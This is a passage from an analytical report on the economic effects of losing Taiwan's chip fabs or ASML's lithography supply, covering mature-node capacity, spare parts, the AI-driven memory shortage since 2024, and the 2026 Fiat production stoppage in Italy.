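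If the leading-edge fabs stopped but the mature-node fabs kept running, carmakers could sell some models with a simpler driver-assistance system, much as ResMed sold apnoea machines without a cellular chip. They would need to redesign and test those models first, and some buyers would get a less safe vehicle.

Losing only Taiwan's leading-edge fabs would have little direct effect on hospitals. If all of Taiwan's fabs stopped, medical devices would be among the easiest products to protect, because their makers use only about 1% of the world's chips. Replacing 31% of those chips would take less than half a percent of the chips still made elsewhere, though this would not help a device whose microcontroller came only from Taiwan.

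### Mature chips with no phone to go into

Even if only the leading-edge fabs stopped, phone and server makers would soon cancel their orders for display drivers, power chips and other mature-node chips. If a mature-node foundry sold half its output to phone makers and phone production fell by 80%, the foundry would lose 40% of its orders although its own plant was undamaged.

These unsold chips do not add to the $930 billion loss, because the value of the unfinished phones already includes them, but they do change who bears it. Workers at mature fabs, packaging plants and phone factories could lose their jobs even if they worked thousands of kilometres from the attack. Rhodium says the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Singapore could suffer major disruption because they package Taiwanese chips or build electronics with them.

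Carmakers and medical device makers might get some of the freed capacity. According to the OECD, about three-quarters of the fabs that make mature processors can also make other types of chip, so many could switch products. New batches and requalification would take months, and panic buying could absorb part of the extra supply.

None of this relief would be available if Taiwan's mature fabs also stopped. The same earthquake damaged both kinds of fab in Tainan, and an attack on leading-edge plants might also damage mature ones or cut off the power and water they share. The loss from an attack aimed only at AI chips could then approach the $2.0 trillion of the second case.

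### How long stocks would last

The loss estimates assume that production falls at once, but companies would first use up their stocks. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks, but the McKinsey study found that many of the biggest US technology companies could operate for several months. Both may be right, since large technology companies can afford to store more chips than small makers of pumps or brake controllers can.

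If every manufacturer had a three-month stock of chips, the first-year loss in the second case would fall from $2.0 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The stock would help much less if the scarcest chips ran out early, as they did in 2021.

The loss could also last longer than a year. After a blockade, undamaged fabs could resume exports within months, according to Bloomberg Economics. Replacing destroyed fabs would take at least the three to five years a new plant usually takes. None of the headline figures covers losses after the first year. Those losses would shrink as buyers redesigned products and found other suppliers, but even if losses halved each year, the second and third years would add $1.5 trillion to a first-year loss of $2.0 trillion.

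### Spare capacity elsewhere

Bloomberg's analysts think carmakers could replace mature chips more easily than the 5 nm processors used for self-driving functions. They are probably right in the long run, because many countries have mature fabs. In 2026, however, those fabs have little room for new customers. The ten largest foundries are using nearly 90% of their 8-inch capacity, up from about 80% in 2025, according to TrendForce (2026). Demand for power chips in AI servers is a main reason. TSMC and Samsung have also been closing 8-inch lines, and TrendForce expects total 8-inch capacity to keep shrinking through the first half of 2027.

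If the world's mature fabs were running at 90% of capacity and those outside Taiwan went up to 100%, they would replace about a quarter of Taiwan's lost production, reducing the shortfall from 31% to 23%. This estimate is generous because fabs need time for maintenance and may not be able to make the missing chips.

According to the OECD, a fab built for analog or power chips cannot make processors or memory, and even fabs at the same node may use processes that are not interchangeable. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) says that companies that get chips from a new source also have to change their software.

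### New plants in the United States, Japan and Europe

The largest new plants are in Arizona. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned US investment to $265 billion and its planned number of US chip and packaging plants to 12, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Most of these plants do not exist yet. The first fab has been running since late 2024, and as of January 2026 the second was due to start production by 2028 and the next four by 2030, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026).

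Finished AI chips will depend on Taiwan for longer than these dates suggest. The first Nvidia AI chip that TSMC made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which connects it with other chips. TSMC's first packaging plants in Arizona should open by 2028. Until then, losing Taiwan's packaging plants could make chips from Arizona unusable, even if the fabs there were undamaged.

Intel and Samsung now offer an alternative to TSMC at the leading edge. Their 2 nm chips reached the market in early 2026, before any product with a TSMC 2 nm chip did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But TechInsights describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity, so neither company could take over much of TSMC's work. TSMC's customers would also have to redesign their chips for a different process.

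TrendForce expects the United States to have 22% of the world's advanced capacity by 2030 and, according to SemiMedia, Taiwan to have about 55%. If Taiwan made 55% of leading-edge processors instead of 62%, the loss in the first case would be $825 billion instead of $930 billion. That 11% reduction would take four more years of very heavy investment. Taiwan's share is falling so slowly because it is building new advanced plants too.

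Japan and Europe are adding less foundry capacity. TrendForce expects capacity to grow by about 10% a year in Japan and about 6.3% in Europe. Japan's expected growth comes mainly from TSMC's plant in Kumamoto and the new chipmaker Rapidus. Japan had only 2% of the world's foundry capacity in 2024, so even rapid growth would leave it with a small share.

Progress on mature chips varies by type. The table compares Taiwan's current capacity, in millions of wafers a month, with the new capacity that the OECD found under construction or planned in the United States, Japan and Germany.

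| Type of chip | New capacity | Taiwan's capacity | New as a share of Taiwan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature processors and microcontrollers | 0.27 (Japan, Germany) | 2.48 | 11% |
| Power chips and discretes | 0.51 (Germany, Japan) | 2.42 | 21% |
| Analog chips | 0.91 (United States, Germany) | 2.09 | 44% |

Microcontrollers, whose shortage delayed production of many cars and medical devices in 2021, are the chips least protected against the loss of Taiwan's plants. China plans to add three times as much capacity for mature processors as Japan and Germany combined. That capacity would help the world if an accident or attack stopped only Taiwan's plants, but in a war over Taiwan, the Chinese chips might disappear from the market too, leaving countries that had switched to them no better off.

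Cost explains much of the slow progress. Industry executives told Mickle that chips made in the United States cost over 25% more than those from Taiwan, and a company that pays the extra price is at a disadvantage as long as Taiwan's plants keep running. McKinsey's Bill Wiseman says executives also expect their competitors to have the same problem if those plants stop, so none of them wants to act first. Much of the harm from a shortage would fall on patients and car buyers, who have no say in where these companies buy their chips.

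## Losing ASML: lithography machines, spare parts and service

New fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany may reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan, but they need lithography machines from the same suppliers as Taiwan's fabs. The largest is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines and a leading maker of DUV machines. If an attack stopped ASML's work, fabs could keep running at first, but leading-edge chipmakers would lose the new machines they need to expand. Fabs of every generation would gradually run short of the spare parts and specialists that keep their machines working.

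### One maker of EUV machines, three of DUV

A lithography machine prints finer lines if its light has a shorter wavelength or its optics gather more light. ASML's *Strategic report* explains the standard formula:

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and *k* depends on the production process. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With 193 nm light and a *k* of 0.3, they print features of about 43 nm. A standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but its 13.5 nm light can print features of about 12 nm. The finest lines on a 28 nm chip are roughly 45 nm wide, so a mature fab does not need EUV.

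Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML says its latest light source builds on 25 years of engineering. *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply* (Tom's Hardware, 2022) reported that neither Canon nor Nikon, ASML's two Japanese rivals, had brought out a commercial EUV machine by January 2022. ASML was still the only maker of EUV machines when it published its report for 2025.

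ASML's rivals Nikon and Canon both make DUV machines. Nikon sells immersion machines and older types, while Canon concentrates on the older types, which print coarser layers. A mature-node fab could in principle replace most of its ASML machines with theirs, but engineers would have to adjust the new machines so that each layer of a chip lines up with the layers below it, and then test the chips again. Nikon and Canon would also need time to increase production, because ASML alone sold 279 DUV machines in 2025.

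The table shows ASML's 2025 sales by type, from its annual accounts (ASML, 2025). Each average price is total sales divided by the number of machines sold, and the totals include some used machines.

| Machine type | Wavelength | Machines sold | Sales | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, high aperture | 13.5 nm | 4 | €1.16 billion | €289 million |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 44 | €10.45 billion | €237 million |
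| DUV, immersion | 193 nm | 131 | €10.31 billion | €79 million |
| DUV, dry | 193 nm | 16 | €0.43 billion | €27 million |
| DUV, krypton fluoride | 248 nm | 78 | €1.00 billion | €13 million |
| DUV, mercury lamp | 365 nm | 54 | €0.31 billion | €6 million |

EUV machines made up 15% of the units ASML sold and almost half of the revenue. Sales of krypton fluoride machines, which print many of the layers on mature chips, fell from 152 in 2024 to 78. ASML's *Financial performance* describes demand from mature fabs outside China as weak. Most of these fabs are buying few new machines, so an end to repairs would hurt them more than an end to deliveries.

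### The slow effect on AI chips

Losing new EUV machines would mainly hold back future AI chips. ASML expects most of the growth in chip capacity up to 2030 to come from memory and from processors at 7 nm and below. Chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the lithography machine arrives, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. If an attack on ASML stopped deliveries of new machines, AI chip output would therefore not be affected by their absence for over a year.

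If the output of AI computing power then stayed level instead of doubling every nine months, the world's total would be about 76% of what it would have been on trend after one year and about 45% after two, compared with 16% after two years if all production of AI chips had ended. The actual totals would probably be higher, because better chip designs would still add computing power. Foundries could also move EUV capacity from phone processors to AI chips, which would shift part of the shortage to phone buyers.

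The EUV machines already in fabs would need spare parts too. These machines are complex, and no other company makes anything similar, so leading-edge production might eventually shrink instead of staying level.

### How far fabs can repair their own machines

DUV machines print most of the layers in the world's chips. One early model, the PAS 5500, dates from the early 1990s. About 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, mainly to make mature chips. ASML says these machines produce around two-thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones.

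A stock of old parts is not enough to keep such old machines running. Some of the PAS 5500's electronics are obsolete, suppliers are ending their support, and engineers who know the machine are retiring. ASML has spent about ten years redesigning circuit boards, recovering documents and reverse-engineering components so that the machines can last until at least 2035. A mature-node fab would find it difficult to do alone what has taken the original manufacturer this much work.

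Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. In the first quarter of 2026, this revenue was 24% higher than a year earlier, according to ASML's *Financial Statements US GAAP Q1 2026* (2026). The growth comes partly from upgrades that make EUV machines faster, so it doesn't measure how many machines would stop without repairs.

Some ASML customers have contracts for full service, while others buy only parts or a limited amount of labour, which suggests that their own technicians do much of the work. ASML also warns investors that customers may do more of their own servicing or hire other companies. Skilled labour is therefore easier to replace than parts.

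Chipmakers seldom publish how often their machines need service. For some light sources, ASML charges by the number of light pulses instead of by the month, which suggests that wear depends heavily on use. A fab that expected a long wait for spare parts could make the parts already in its machines last longer by printing fewer wafers, but it would lose output sooner.

Fabs rarely disclose their stocks of spare parts. At the end of 2025, ASML held €5.3 billion of raw materials, partly to support machines already in use, and €2.1 billion of finished products. It reuses 90% of the parts returned from customers and its own factories, and it increasingly repairs them near the customer. Some of ASML's service network might survive an attack on its factories and keep fabs supplied for a while, but the supply would run down if the factories could no longer make the components used in repairs.

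Used machines would help only a few fabs. ASML sold 27 used lithography machines in 2025, down from 38 in 2024 (ASML, 2026). The whole market is larger because chipmakers also sell machines to one another, but they seldom do so. Moving a machine also takes specialists, whom other fabs would need for repairs.

### The Berlin fire of January 2022

A fire has already tested ASML's supply of parts on a small scale. It broke out at the company's Berlin factory on the night of 2 January 2022 and injured nobody, according to ASML (2022). The factory makes components such as the tables and clamps that hold wafers in place. The fire burned about 200 square metres, a third of the area burned at Renesas's Naka plant.

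According to ASML (2022), the factory was making DUV components again by 7 January, and the company expected to make up for the disruption without missing its DUV production targets. The damage was worse for EUV, because the fire had reached an area that makes wafer clamps. ASML was still working out how to limit the effect on new machines and on repairs in customers' fabs. Later that month it said it expected no effect on its output for the year, despite significant damage, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASML CEO* (2022).

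That was a forecast, and Renesas had missed several of its own after the Naka fire. Lasting damage from the ASML fire is unlikely, since ASML sold 53 EUV machines in 2023, more than in either of the next two years. No chipmaker appears to have reported losing output because of it. A clamp shortage of a few weeks would mostly have delayed new machines, while those already in fabs kept printing wafers.

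The quick recovery in Berlin is weak evidence of how fast ASML would recover from an attack that destroyed several factories, because in Berlin it still had its engineers, its designs and nearly all of its suppliers.

### Limits on servicing machines in China

Restrictions on servicing chipmaking equipment in China are a longer test of how fabs cope with reduced support, though they are much milder than a complete loss of service. In October 2022 the United States restricted the support that Americans could give to advanced Chinese fabs. The Netherlands followed in 2023 with rules requiring ASML to get government approval to maintain, repair or supply parts for some immersion machines in China, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Faces Tighter Dutch Restrictions on Servicing Chip Equipment in China* (2023).

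In August 2024 the Dutch government reportedly planned to let ASML's licences to service its best immersion machines in China expire at the end of the year (van Gerven 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). Data Center Dynamics concluded in *Dutch govt to stop ASML from maintaining lithography gear* that Chinese chipmakers would no longer be able to make cutting-edge chips. Within weeks, the Dutch foreign ministry said that ASML needed licences for parts and software but indicated that it planned no further limits on servicing, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*.

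Chinese chip production did not collapse. ASML's total sales in China fell only slightly, from €10.2 billion in 2024 to €9.5 billion in 2025, and China's mature-chip capacity has kept growing. But nobody appears to have measured how much the licences slowed repairs. Most of ASML's Chinese customers make mature chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*, and many of their machines are older types that the rules don't cover. The Chinese case therefore shows that fabs can keep operating when some machines require licences, but it doesn't show that they could operate without ASML.

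The MATCH Act, a proposed US law, would ban servicing of the roughly 343 ASML immersion machines in China, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). The ban would cover repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The Dutch government has rejected the bill (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026)). Congress may vote in mid-December on adding it to the annual defence bill.

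ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that other technicians could service the machines, and that a ban would push China to build a permanent repair industry. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief also says the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in this argument, since the bill puts up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Fouquet's claim about technicians is believable for routine work, but they would still need lenses, lasers and software.

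If the bill passed, some of the harm would reach civilians, because immersion machines also print chips at mature nodes such as 28 and 40 nm, including car microcontrollers. But Chinese fabs have had years of warning in which to store parts and train staff. Fabs that lost access to ASML in a sudden attack would probably do worse.

### How fast production might fall

A simple calculation shows how quickly a fab could lose its machines. Let *f* be the share of machines that have a serious breakdown each year, and *r* the share of those breakdowns that the fab can repair without ASML. After *t* years,

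share of machines still working = (1 − *f* × (1 − *r*))^*t*

Suppose a fab has 100 machines, 20% break down each year, and its staff can repair half of those. In the first year, twenty machines fail and staff repair ten, which leaves 90. The fab has 81 working machines after two years and 73 after three. The table shows the share still working after three years under other assumptions. All the rates are illustrative, because neither ASML nor its customers publish the real ones.

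| Serious breakdowns per year | Fab repairs 50% | Fab repairs 75% | Fab repairs 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| 20% | 73% | 86% | 94% |
| 40% | 51% | 73% | 88% |

The effect of losing ASML ranges from a minor nuisance to the loss of half the machines. A fab's own repair skills matter as much as the reliability of its machines. Raising the share of breakdowns it can fix itself from 50% to 75% has the same effect as halving the breakdown rate.

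Chip output would start to fall later than the number of working machines. A fab that normally uses 90% of its lithography capacity could lose a tenth of its machines before it had to make fewer chips. In the first example, losing that many takes a year. A year's stock of spare parts would delay the decline by another year.

Fabs could also take parts from broken machines. If each machine they stripped provided parts for three others, the fab in the example would lose two or three machines in the first year instead of ten. This works only while different parts fail, because if every broken machine needs a new laser, none of them can supply one.

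Lack of calibration would also speed up the decline, because a machine that still runs can print layers slightly out of line, and more of its chips then fail their tests. Small fabs could lose capacity more suddenly than the average suggests. If a fab has only three immersion machines, each with a 10% chance per year of a breakdown it can't repair, it has a 27% chance of losing at least one within a year. Losing one would remove a third of its immersion capacity at once.

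### Would there be time to prevent serious harm?

The damage would build up over months and years, which is the main reason for optimism. In the first weeks, fabs would use their own spare parts and postpone less urgent maintenance. Repairs would then take longer, and some machines would stand idle. Carmakers and device makers could use this time to stockpile chips and approve other suppliers, which they could not do after the sudden loss of a large fab. Governments could send the remaining parts to the fabs that make the most important chips.

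The opposing view is that specialist suppliers would take too long to replace. ASML buys from about 5,100 companies, and many of its components have only one supplier. It tries to keep a second company able to make some of these parts, but says this is often uneconomic for EUV. It also says that engineers with the right skills are scarce and seldom found in other industries. An attack that killed many of these engineers could do more lasting damage than one that destroyed only buildings.

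The pessimists are probably right about EUV, since no other company could supply the machines within a few years. For DUV, much depends on how soon someone can make spare parts again. In the example where 20% of machines break down each year and half of those are repaired, a fab would still have 81% of its machines working after two years. If parts became available then, it could repair many of the others. After five years without parts, 59% would still work.

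Even a moderate decline could be expensive if it affected mature fabs everywhere. By Elliott and Jackson's rule, losing 10% of the world's mature chips for a year could delay as much as $500 billion of finished goods. The true loss would probably be well below that, because many fabs also have Canon and Nikon machines and buyers would have time to adapt. But losing that much mature capacity would be enough to cause car shortages like those of 2021.

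The remaining parts and engineers might not go where civilians need them most. Four customers accounted for 61% of ASML's sales in 2025, and its growth came largely from demand for AI chips. A small fab that makes microcontrollers for hospital pumps would have little influence over whose machines were repaired first. Without rules on who gets parts and service first, mature fabs could lose production even if there were enough parts to keep them running.

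## The memory shortage since 2024: when AI demand takes civilian supply

Civilians can lose their supply of chips without an attack, even while every fab and lithography machine keeps working. Memory chips have been scarce since 2024 because AI data centres buy so many of them, and makers of phones, computers and cars have had to pay more or accept fewer. Losing the leading-edge fabs would remove much of this AI demand, and civilians might then get some of the memory capacity back.

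### Why AI memory takes capacity from ordinary memory

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) holds the data a phone, computer or car is using. NAND flash, the other main type of memory, keeps files such as photos when the power is off.

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they would spend much of their time waiting for data if they relied on ordinary DRAM. HBM is a stack of thin DRAM chips that sits beside the processor and has thousands of connections running through it. HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same kind of production line, so each wafer a manufacturer uses for HBM leaves one fewer for phones and laptops.

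A gigabyte of HBM also takes up more of a wafer than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Micron, one of the three companies that make most of the world's DRAM, puts the ratio at more than three to one and rising, according to S&P Global (2026). The connections between the stacked layers need space on each chip, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. If adding each layer succeeded 99% of the time, only 89% of 12-layer stacks would work.

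If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, an AI processor with 288 GB of HBM uses capacity that could have produced 864 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 108 phones with 8 GB each. At the same ratio, a manufacturer that moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM makes about 7% less memory in total, even though its fabs are as busy as before.

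AI data centres also buy large amounts of ordinary DRAM for their servers. Micron reported in its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that its yearly sales of HBM and two kinds of server memory had grown more than fivefold, to $10 billion. According to a TrendForce forecast reported by 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, cloud companies were ordering still more server memory by late 2026 because AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, also need general-purpose servers.

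In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix that envisaged up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its Stargate data centres. This possible future demand is the source of the widely repeated but misleading claim that OpenAI uses about 40% of the world's DRAM. Nobody appears to have shown that it receives anything close to that share.

### How much prices have risen

Published forecasts of DRAM prices for 2026 differ. TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 13–18% in the third quarter, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). It forecast that ordinary DRAM would rise another 10–15% in the fourth. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives much higher estimates that TrendForce collected from other reports.

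| Quarter of 2026 | TrendForce's forecast | Estimates in Eastmoney |
|---|---|---|
| Second | | About 80% |
| Third | 13–18% | About 40% |
| Fourth | 10–15% | About 20% |

If the higher estimates were right, DRAM prices would have tripled in nine months. As a rough check, the industry's revenue grew 24.5% in the third quarter, to over $192.6 billion, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). If average prices had risen 40%, manufacturers would have shipped 11% less memory than in the second quarter. With a rise of 13–18%, they would have shipped 6–10% more, which seems more likely since they were expanding capacity.

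Price increases differ widely between buyers. Nearly half of all DRAM purchases fall under long-term agreements that cap the price, according to Yicai. If prices rose by 5% in a quarter for the capped half and by 12% on average, they would rise by 19% for the other half. The higher estimates may therefore describe what buyers without such agreements paid.

Even on the lower figures, DRAM makers would take in about $770 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, more than the whole chip industry did in 2024. TrendForce expects smaller price increases in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly forecasts add up to a further rise of 8–31% over the year. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027, and neither firm predicts an early return to the old prices.

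Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. This seems to conflict with TrendForce's view that total shipments are still growing, but both could be right if the cuts affect only some buyers, such as those without long-term agreements.

New fabs will take time to build. A summary on moomoo of Micron's June 2026 investor call lists long construction times, permits and a lack of skilled workers among the obstacles.

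Ordinary buyers have to compete for memory with the largest cloud companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that these companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will grow from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 they invested in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory in 2026 and $202 in 2027, while their spending on everything else would fall from $105 to $95. This forecast may be too high, since companies that had to cut back on processors and buildings would probably buy less memory too.

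### Phones, computers and cars

Phone production has been shrinking as memory gets more expensive, according to the TrendForce forecast in 蘇. Despite this, phone makers' allocations remain tight because memory manufacturers keep moving capacity to server memory. Laptops made with expensive memory are now reaching shops, which hurts sales. Computer makers still buy as much memory as they can because they expect even less to be available in 2027.

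Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that consumer electronics makers are increasingly struggling to absorb the cost of memory. Makers of cheap devices can absorb the least. Suppose a $150 phone contains $20 worth of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $60 worth. If memory prices triple and makers pass on the full increase, the cheaper phone's price rises by 27% and the other's by 12%. These hypothetical prices show why people who can only afford a basic phone may suffer most.

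Some buyers are trying to return to older types of memory. A few computer brands have considered GDDR6, an older graphics memory, to save money, but its manufacturers are cutting production and gradually leaving that market. The largest memory makers are also reducing output of the types used in televisions and home network equipment, so these products depend heavily on Taiwanese suppliers. The AI boom has thus made these products more vulnerable to an attack on Taiwan.

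Cars need memory mainly for screens and driver assistance. Cars with many such features are among the products hit hardest, especially in China, according to *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed* (Huang, 2026). By July 2026, General Motors had warned of much higher costs, and the Chinese carmaker BYD had raised its prices for driver assistance by 20% (Morales, 2026, *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars*). Other carmakers absorbed higher costs and tried to secure their supplies (Huang, 2026, *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains*).

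These effects are milder than those of the 2021 shortage, which left thousands of unfinished cars in car parks. Buyers now pay more, postpone a purchase or do without a feature.

### From memory to other car chips

In July it was still reasonable to think the shortage would not stop car factories. Huang (2026) reported in *AI-driven chip price increases put automakers on alert as shortages stay limited* that chip suppliers had raised prices once or twice and tightened allocations in the first half of the year. Supply-chain sources told Huang that car production had so far remained stable.

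In November, however, Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said that the car industry was suffering "quite heavily" because some of his competitors had moved capacity away from basic parts, according to Claims Journal. Jean-Marc Chery, who heads STMicroelectronics, said that some foundries and packaging companies were turning away from mainstream chips. A car chip and an AI server's power chip may compete for the same packaging plant even if they come from different fabs.

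Both men run companies that benefit when customers fear a shortage and order early. Nexperia also has its own reason for being short of capacity, because the 2025 dispute cut its Dutch side off from its largest packaging plant. Chery's account is harder to dismiss because he had little reason to publicize delays. He said his company's own fabs gave it some protection, but the wait for its microcontrollers had reportedly passed a year by September.

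The evidence indicates that AI demand was lengthening waits and raising prices for car chips by late 2026, but there is no estimate of how many cars it kept from being built.

### What stopped Fiat's production in Italy?

On 2 November 2026 Stellantis, which owns Fiat, said it was short of a component for the control unit of its N3 GSE engine. It warned that the problem could last through November and December at its Pomigliano d'Arco and Mirafiori plants, according to Sky TG24's *Stellantis, possibili stop a Mirafiori e Pomigliano per componenti* (2026). The most affected model, the Fiat Pandina, was Italy's best-selling car in the first nine months of the year.

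The missing component is reportedly a chip, according to Calvarano (2026), in *Fiat Pandina e 500 Hybrid, produzione a rischio fino a dicembre*. Workers in Mirafiori's body shop were on furlough from 2 to 6 November. More than 400 others, at a plant that makes gearboxes for the Pandina and the Fiat 500, were on furlough until 8 November. The gearbox plant had no reported shortage of its own, but its gearboxes weren't needed while the cars lacked engines. This matches how disruption from a missing part spreads in Elliott and Jackson's model.

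That AI demand caused the stoppage is only an inference, because Stellantis's statement did not explain why the component was missing. Yang (2026), in *Stellantis warns chip shortages could disrupt Fiat production in Italy*, describes a shortage of critical electronic components that had already affected October sales. Italian press reports name the parts maker Marelli as the possible supplier, but Calvarano notes that nobody has confirmed this and that the origin of the problem is still unclear.

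The timing fits the AI explanation, since other chip suppliers were complaining about diverted capacity in the same month. But a manufacturing fault, a contract dispute or a supplier's financial trouble would look the same from outside. To settle the question, someone would have to identify the chip and its manufacturer and find out whether the manufacturer had given the capacity to AI customers.

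In a later warning, on 12 November, Stellantis's chief executive, Antonio Filosa, predicted high inflation in raw materials and semiconductors in 2027 and perhaps 2028, which the company was already measuring in billions, according to il Giornale's *Stellantis, è allarme sul caro microchip* (2026). EconoTimes' *Filosa Warns of Raw-Material and Semiconductor Inflation at Stellantis in 2027* (2026) reports that a spokesperson later explained that the billions referred to the company's total yearly costs, not additional charges. Filosa's warning does not settle the question either, because he was talking about future prices and not the missing engine component.

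Weak orders, not a lack of parts, had stopped the Mirafiori plant for two weeks in October. When it stopped for three days in September, the company blamed a lack of engines, while the union Fiom blamed disappointing sales, as Sky TG24 reported in *Stellantis, stop alla produzione nello stabilimento di Mirafiori* (2026). A company with unsold cars may prefer to blame a parts shortage.

Italian car buyers as a group were not short of cars. New registrations rose 4.8% in October from a year earlier, while Stellantis's registrations, excluding its Chinese partner Leapmotor, fell 9.5%, according to il Giornale's *Stellantis, allarme forniture* (2026). Stellantis therefore sold about 14% fewer cars than if it had grown with the market. Some of that gap is due to Chinese competitors, whose sales nearly doubled. The missing component mainly harmed furloughed workers and the company, because buyers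 could choose another brand. Buyers would have had fewer alternatives if the same chip had been missing from every brand's engines.

### Capacity that an attack could free

An AI server can't work without its processor, so an attack that stopped the supply of processors would also reduce demand for HBM, power chips and packaging. Taiwan makes 62% of the most advanced processors, so losing its leading-edge fabs might cut AI server production by about that much.

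Suppose a memory manufacturer uses 30% of its wafers for HBM and the rest for ordinary DRAM. If HBM orders fall by 62% and the manufacturer switches all the freed wafers to ordinary DRAM, its ordinary DRAM output rises by 27%. The gain would be 16% if HBM had taken 20% of the wafers, and 41% if it had taken 40%. The shares are illustrative, but the results suggest that losing AI customers could end a memory shortage quickly.

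Phone and computer makers would gain little from the extra memory because they would also be short of processors. It would mainly help makers of products that use older processors, such as cars, televisions, routers and hospital equipment. Since phones and computers normally use a lot of memory, memory manufacturers might soon have more than they could sell.

Memory has a long history of such reversals. Manufacturers expand when prices are high, the new supply drives prices down, and they then cut back (Fortune, 2026). Past cycles suggest that prices could fall fast after an attack, but that the relief might be temporary, because manufacturers would probably cut production again, as they did in the 2022–2023 downturn.

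Some AI demand would continue, because the owners of existing data centres could still add ordinary server memory and storage to their machines. They might even want more of both if they could no longer buy new processors and had to get more work out of the old ones.

### Which production lines can switch

Freed capacity helps civilians only if it can make something they need. The table gives a rough assessment.

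| Capacity that AI companies no longer need | Could supply | Could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafer lines used for HBM | Ordinary memory for cars, televisions and routers | Microcontrollers, power chips |
| Lines for server power chips | Some power chips for cars and industry | Memory, processors |
| Advanced packaging that joins HBM to processors | Other large processors | Most diodes and microcontrollers |
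| Ordinary packaging and testing | Car and industrial chips in similar packages | Chips in packages it has no equipment for |

Finished HBM stacks could not go into cars or phones, which have no place to connect them. The manufacturer would have to start new wafers and wait months. A carmaker would then have to requalify any memory from a production line it had not approved.

Experience in 2026 suggests that even small changes in output, within one family of products, are slow. When cloud companies wanted more low-capacity server memory, manufacturers increased its share of their output but still could not match demand. According to the forecast in 蘇, they were limited by shortages of components and of packaging and testing capacity, and by the limited flexibility of their wafer lines.

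Freeing capacity now used for AI is most likely to help carmakers and medical device makers get power chips. AI servers are a main reason 8-inch fabs are so full, and some of those fabs already make similar chips for cars. The relief would be smaller for microcontrollers. Memory lines cannot make them, so a fall in HBM orders would not help a manufacturer that lacks microcontrollers for its hospital pumps, though freed foundry and packaging capacity could.

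There would be much less relief if the attack also damaged memory fabs, mature fabs or packaging plants.

### When civilians would be outbid

Hoarding could use up the freed capacity before civilians benefit from it. Suppose a fab sells 20% of its power chips to AI server makers and 80% to other customers. If AI orders fall by 62%, about 12% of the fab's output becomes free. If the other customers each try to build up an extra 30 days of stock within 90 days, they need another 27% of the fab's output, more than twice what has become free. If they spread their purchases over a year, they need less than 7%, and the shortage eases.

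In this example, the two effects balance if customers take about 194 days to build up their stocks. Buyers who remembered 2021 would probably stock up much faster, so small manufacturers could find it harder to get chips in the first months even though total demand from AI companies had fallen. The shortage would ease once other buyers had filled their warehouses, unless they then decided to store even more.

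AI companies might also keep their orders for memory and power chips. If they expected the leading-edge fabs to recover within months, they could stockpile these chips to be first to build servers again. Their long-term agreements might also oblige them to keep buying. They can afford to hold the stock. At the prices TrendForce expects for the newest HBM in 2027, $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, the memory for one 288 GB processor costs roughly $7,000 to $13,000. By comparison, all the chips in an average car cost about $500 in 2020.

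A loss that lasted for years would create a different danger, because AI companies would have reason to redesign their processors for older nodes. If an older node delivered a quarter as much computing power per wafer, a company would need four wafers to replace each one it lost. The redesigned processors would also use more electricity, which would raise demand for power chips.

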